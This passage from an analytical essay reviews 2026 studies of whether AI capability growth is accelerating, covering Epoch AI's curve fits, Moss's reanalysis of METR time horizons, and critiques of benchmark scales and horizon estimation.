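Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. To each it fitted eight shapes:

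- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others
- a straight line with at most one bend
- a line that speeds up logarithmically
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

The measure uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means its growth rate also grows exponentially.

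Epoch AI judged the shapes by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each shape to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates between records so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

The two separate lines gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating shapes predicted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the precise rate of growth.

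A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no speed-up. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

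This is the best evidence in the combined data that a new method started a new curve, but it covers only the take-off, because none of Epoch AI's eight shapes flattens. In a stack of S-curves, the line for non-reasoning models would level off, but it keeps rising at a third to a half of the newer slope. Splitting the models at reasoning also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

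### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, took a statistical approach to Epoch AI's question and tested whether the data are enough to distinguish between shapes at all. He reanalysed the results task by task using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. He modelled ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve that flattens at a ceiling.

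All four fitted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The table gives the average predicted date at which a model reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of each length, with 95% intervals.

| Shape | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
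| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Under the straight-line fit, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. Moss notes that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

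Someone from METR replied that including older models, going back to GPT-2, would probably rule out some of the shapes. Moss refitted the four curves to all the data, and they still scored about the same, although a kink appeared around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fit well. He did not try a line with a bend there, which Epoch AI's results suggest would have fit better.

Moss's other finding, that METR overstates horizons at 80% reliability by roughly a factor of ten, is more doubtful. Moss argued that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and that the hard ones pull the average down. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and instead got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mixed measured human times with estimates, which are much noisier. He also recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, which now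 matter most for the trend, had measured times.

### The vertical axis

Saying that a curve is flattening requires a scale on which a one-point gain always means the same improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no such scale. Benchmarks can rank models, but the evidence is equally consistent with any stretching of the axis that keeps the ranking.

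The benchmark example used earlier to introduce the logistic function illustrates the problem. Its score rose from 1.1% to 98.9% in six years along an S-curve. Plotting the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), shows the same information as a straight line with no midpoint, rising from −4.5 to 4.5 at 1.5 a year.

Combined measures apply a similar transformation, through the logistic curves that Epoch AI fits to benchmarks and METR fits to tasks. If ability rises steadily, every benchmark produces an S-curve, but the index produces a straight line. The way the combined measures are built therefore removes the S-curves seen on individual benchmarks.

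Lewis shows that the ECI and the time horizon carry nearly the same information, though they look very different on a chart. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in a model's overall score corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady gains in ability. Taking the hours literally also leads to the odd conclusion that models improved more from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon rose by 426 minutes, than in all earlier progress, which totaled 293 minutes.

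His suggestion most damaging to the stacked description is that the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the horizon speeds up at about the point where models finish the short set. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would produce a bend at the join. The ECI has a similar problem, because benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning at which the new models excel. WeirdML, a single test with no join, shows no bend.

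Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may simply be sharper, and the statistical model may already account for that correctly. Epoch AI's explanation of WeirdML, that developers did not train for it, fits equally well. Separating the two explanations would require testing old and new models on the same tasks, evenly spread in difficulty and equally sharp throughout.

An arbitrary scale still supports some tests, so I would not go as far as Lewis, who prefers economic indicators as the least bad summary. For example, a forecast that a model's time horizon will stay below five hours is right or wrong whatever an hour on that scale represents.

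### Do equal jumps mean equal progress?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises nearly in proportion to the logarithm elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

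Their estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR-style ones on all 12 scores they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. That range covers much of the slow stretch after GPT-4, so the horizons of those models are a poor measure of how fast ability was improving.

The overall trend changes little. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's ability directly, without converting them to human time, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's chart seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The fitting method did not create it, because the method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons.

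They are more sceptical about extending the chart. The longest tasks take people up to 30 hours, and for 29% of all tasks METR relies on an expert's guess instead of measured times. Difficulty may not keep rising in proportion to length for longer tasks. If another flat region lies beyond 30 hours, models could cross it quickly, and the chart would show a take-off that came from the tasks. An unusually steep region would look like saturation for the same reason.

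### Longer tasks and judgement

METR released an updated chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

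The difference matches the one Epoch AI suspected in April. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may improve only some of the abilities people mean by capability. Scores on checkable tasks could then keep rising while research judgement improves along a separate, slower curve, or has barely begun to improve.

The gap may also be wide in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that tasks there are messier and the horizons far shorter than METR's chart would suggest. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Because this period is short and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, we can't yet tell from his figures whether growth on real work is flattening or was always slower.
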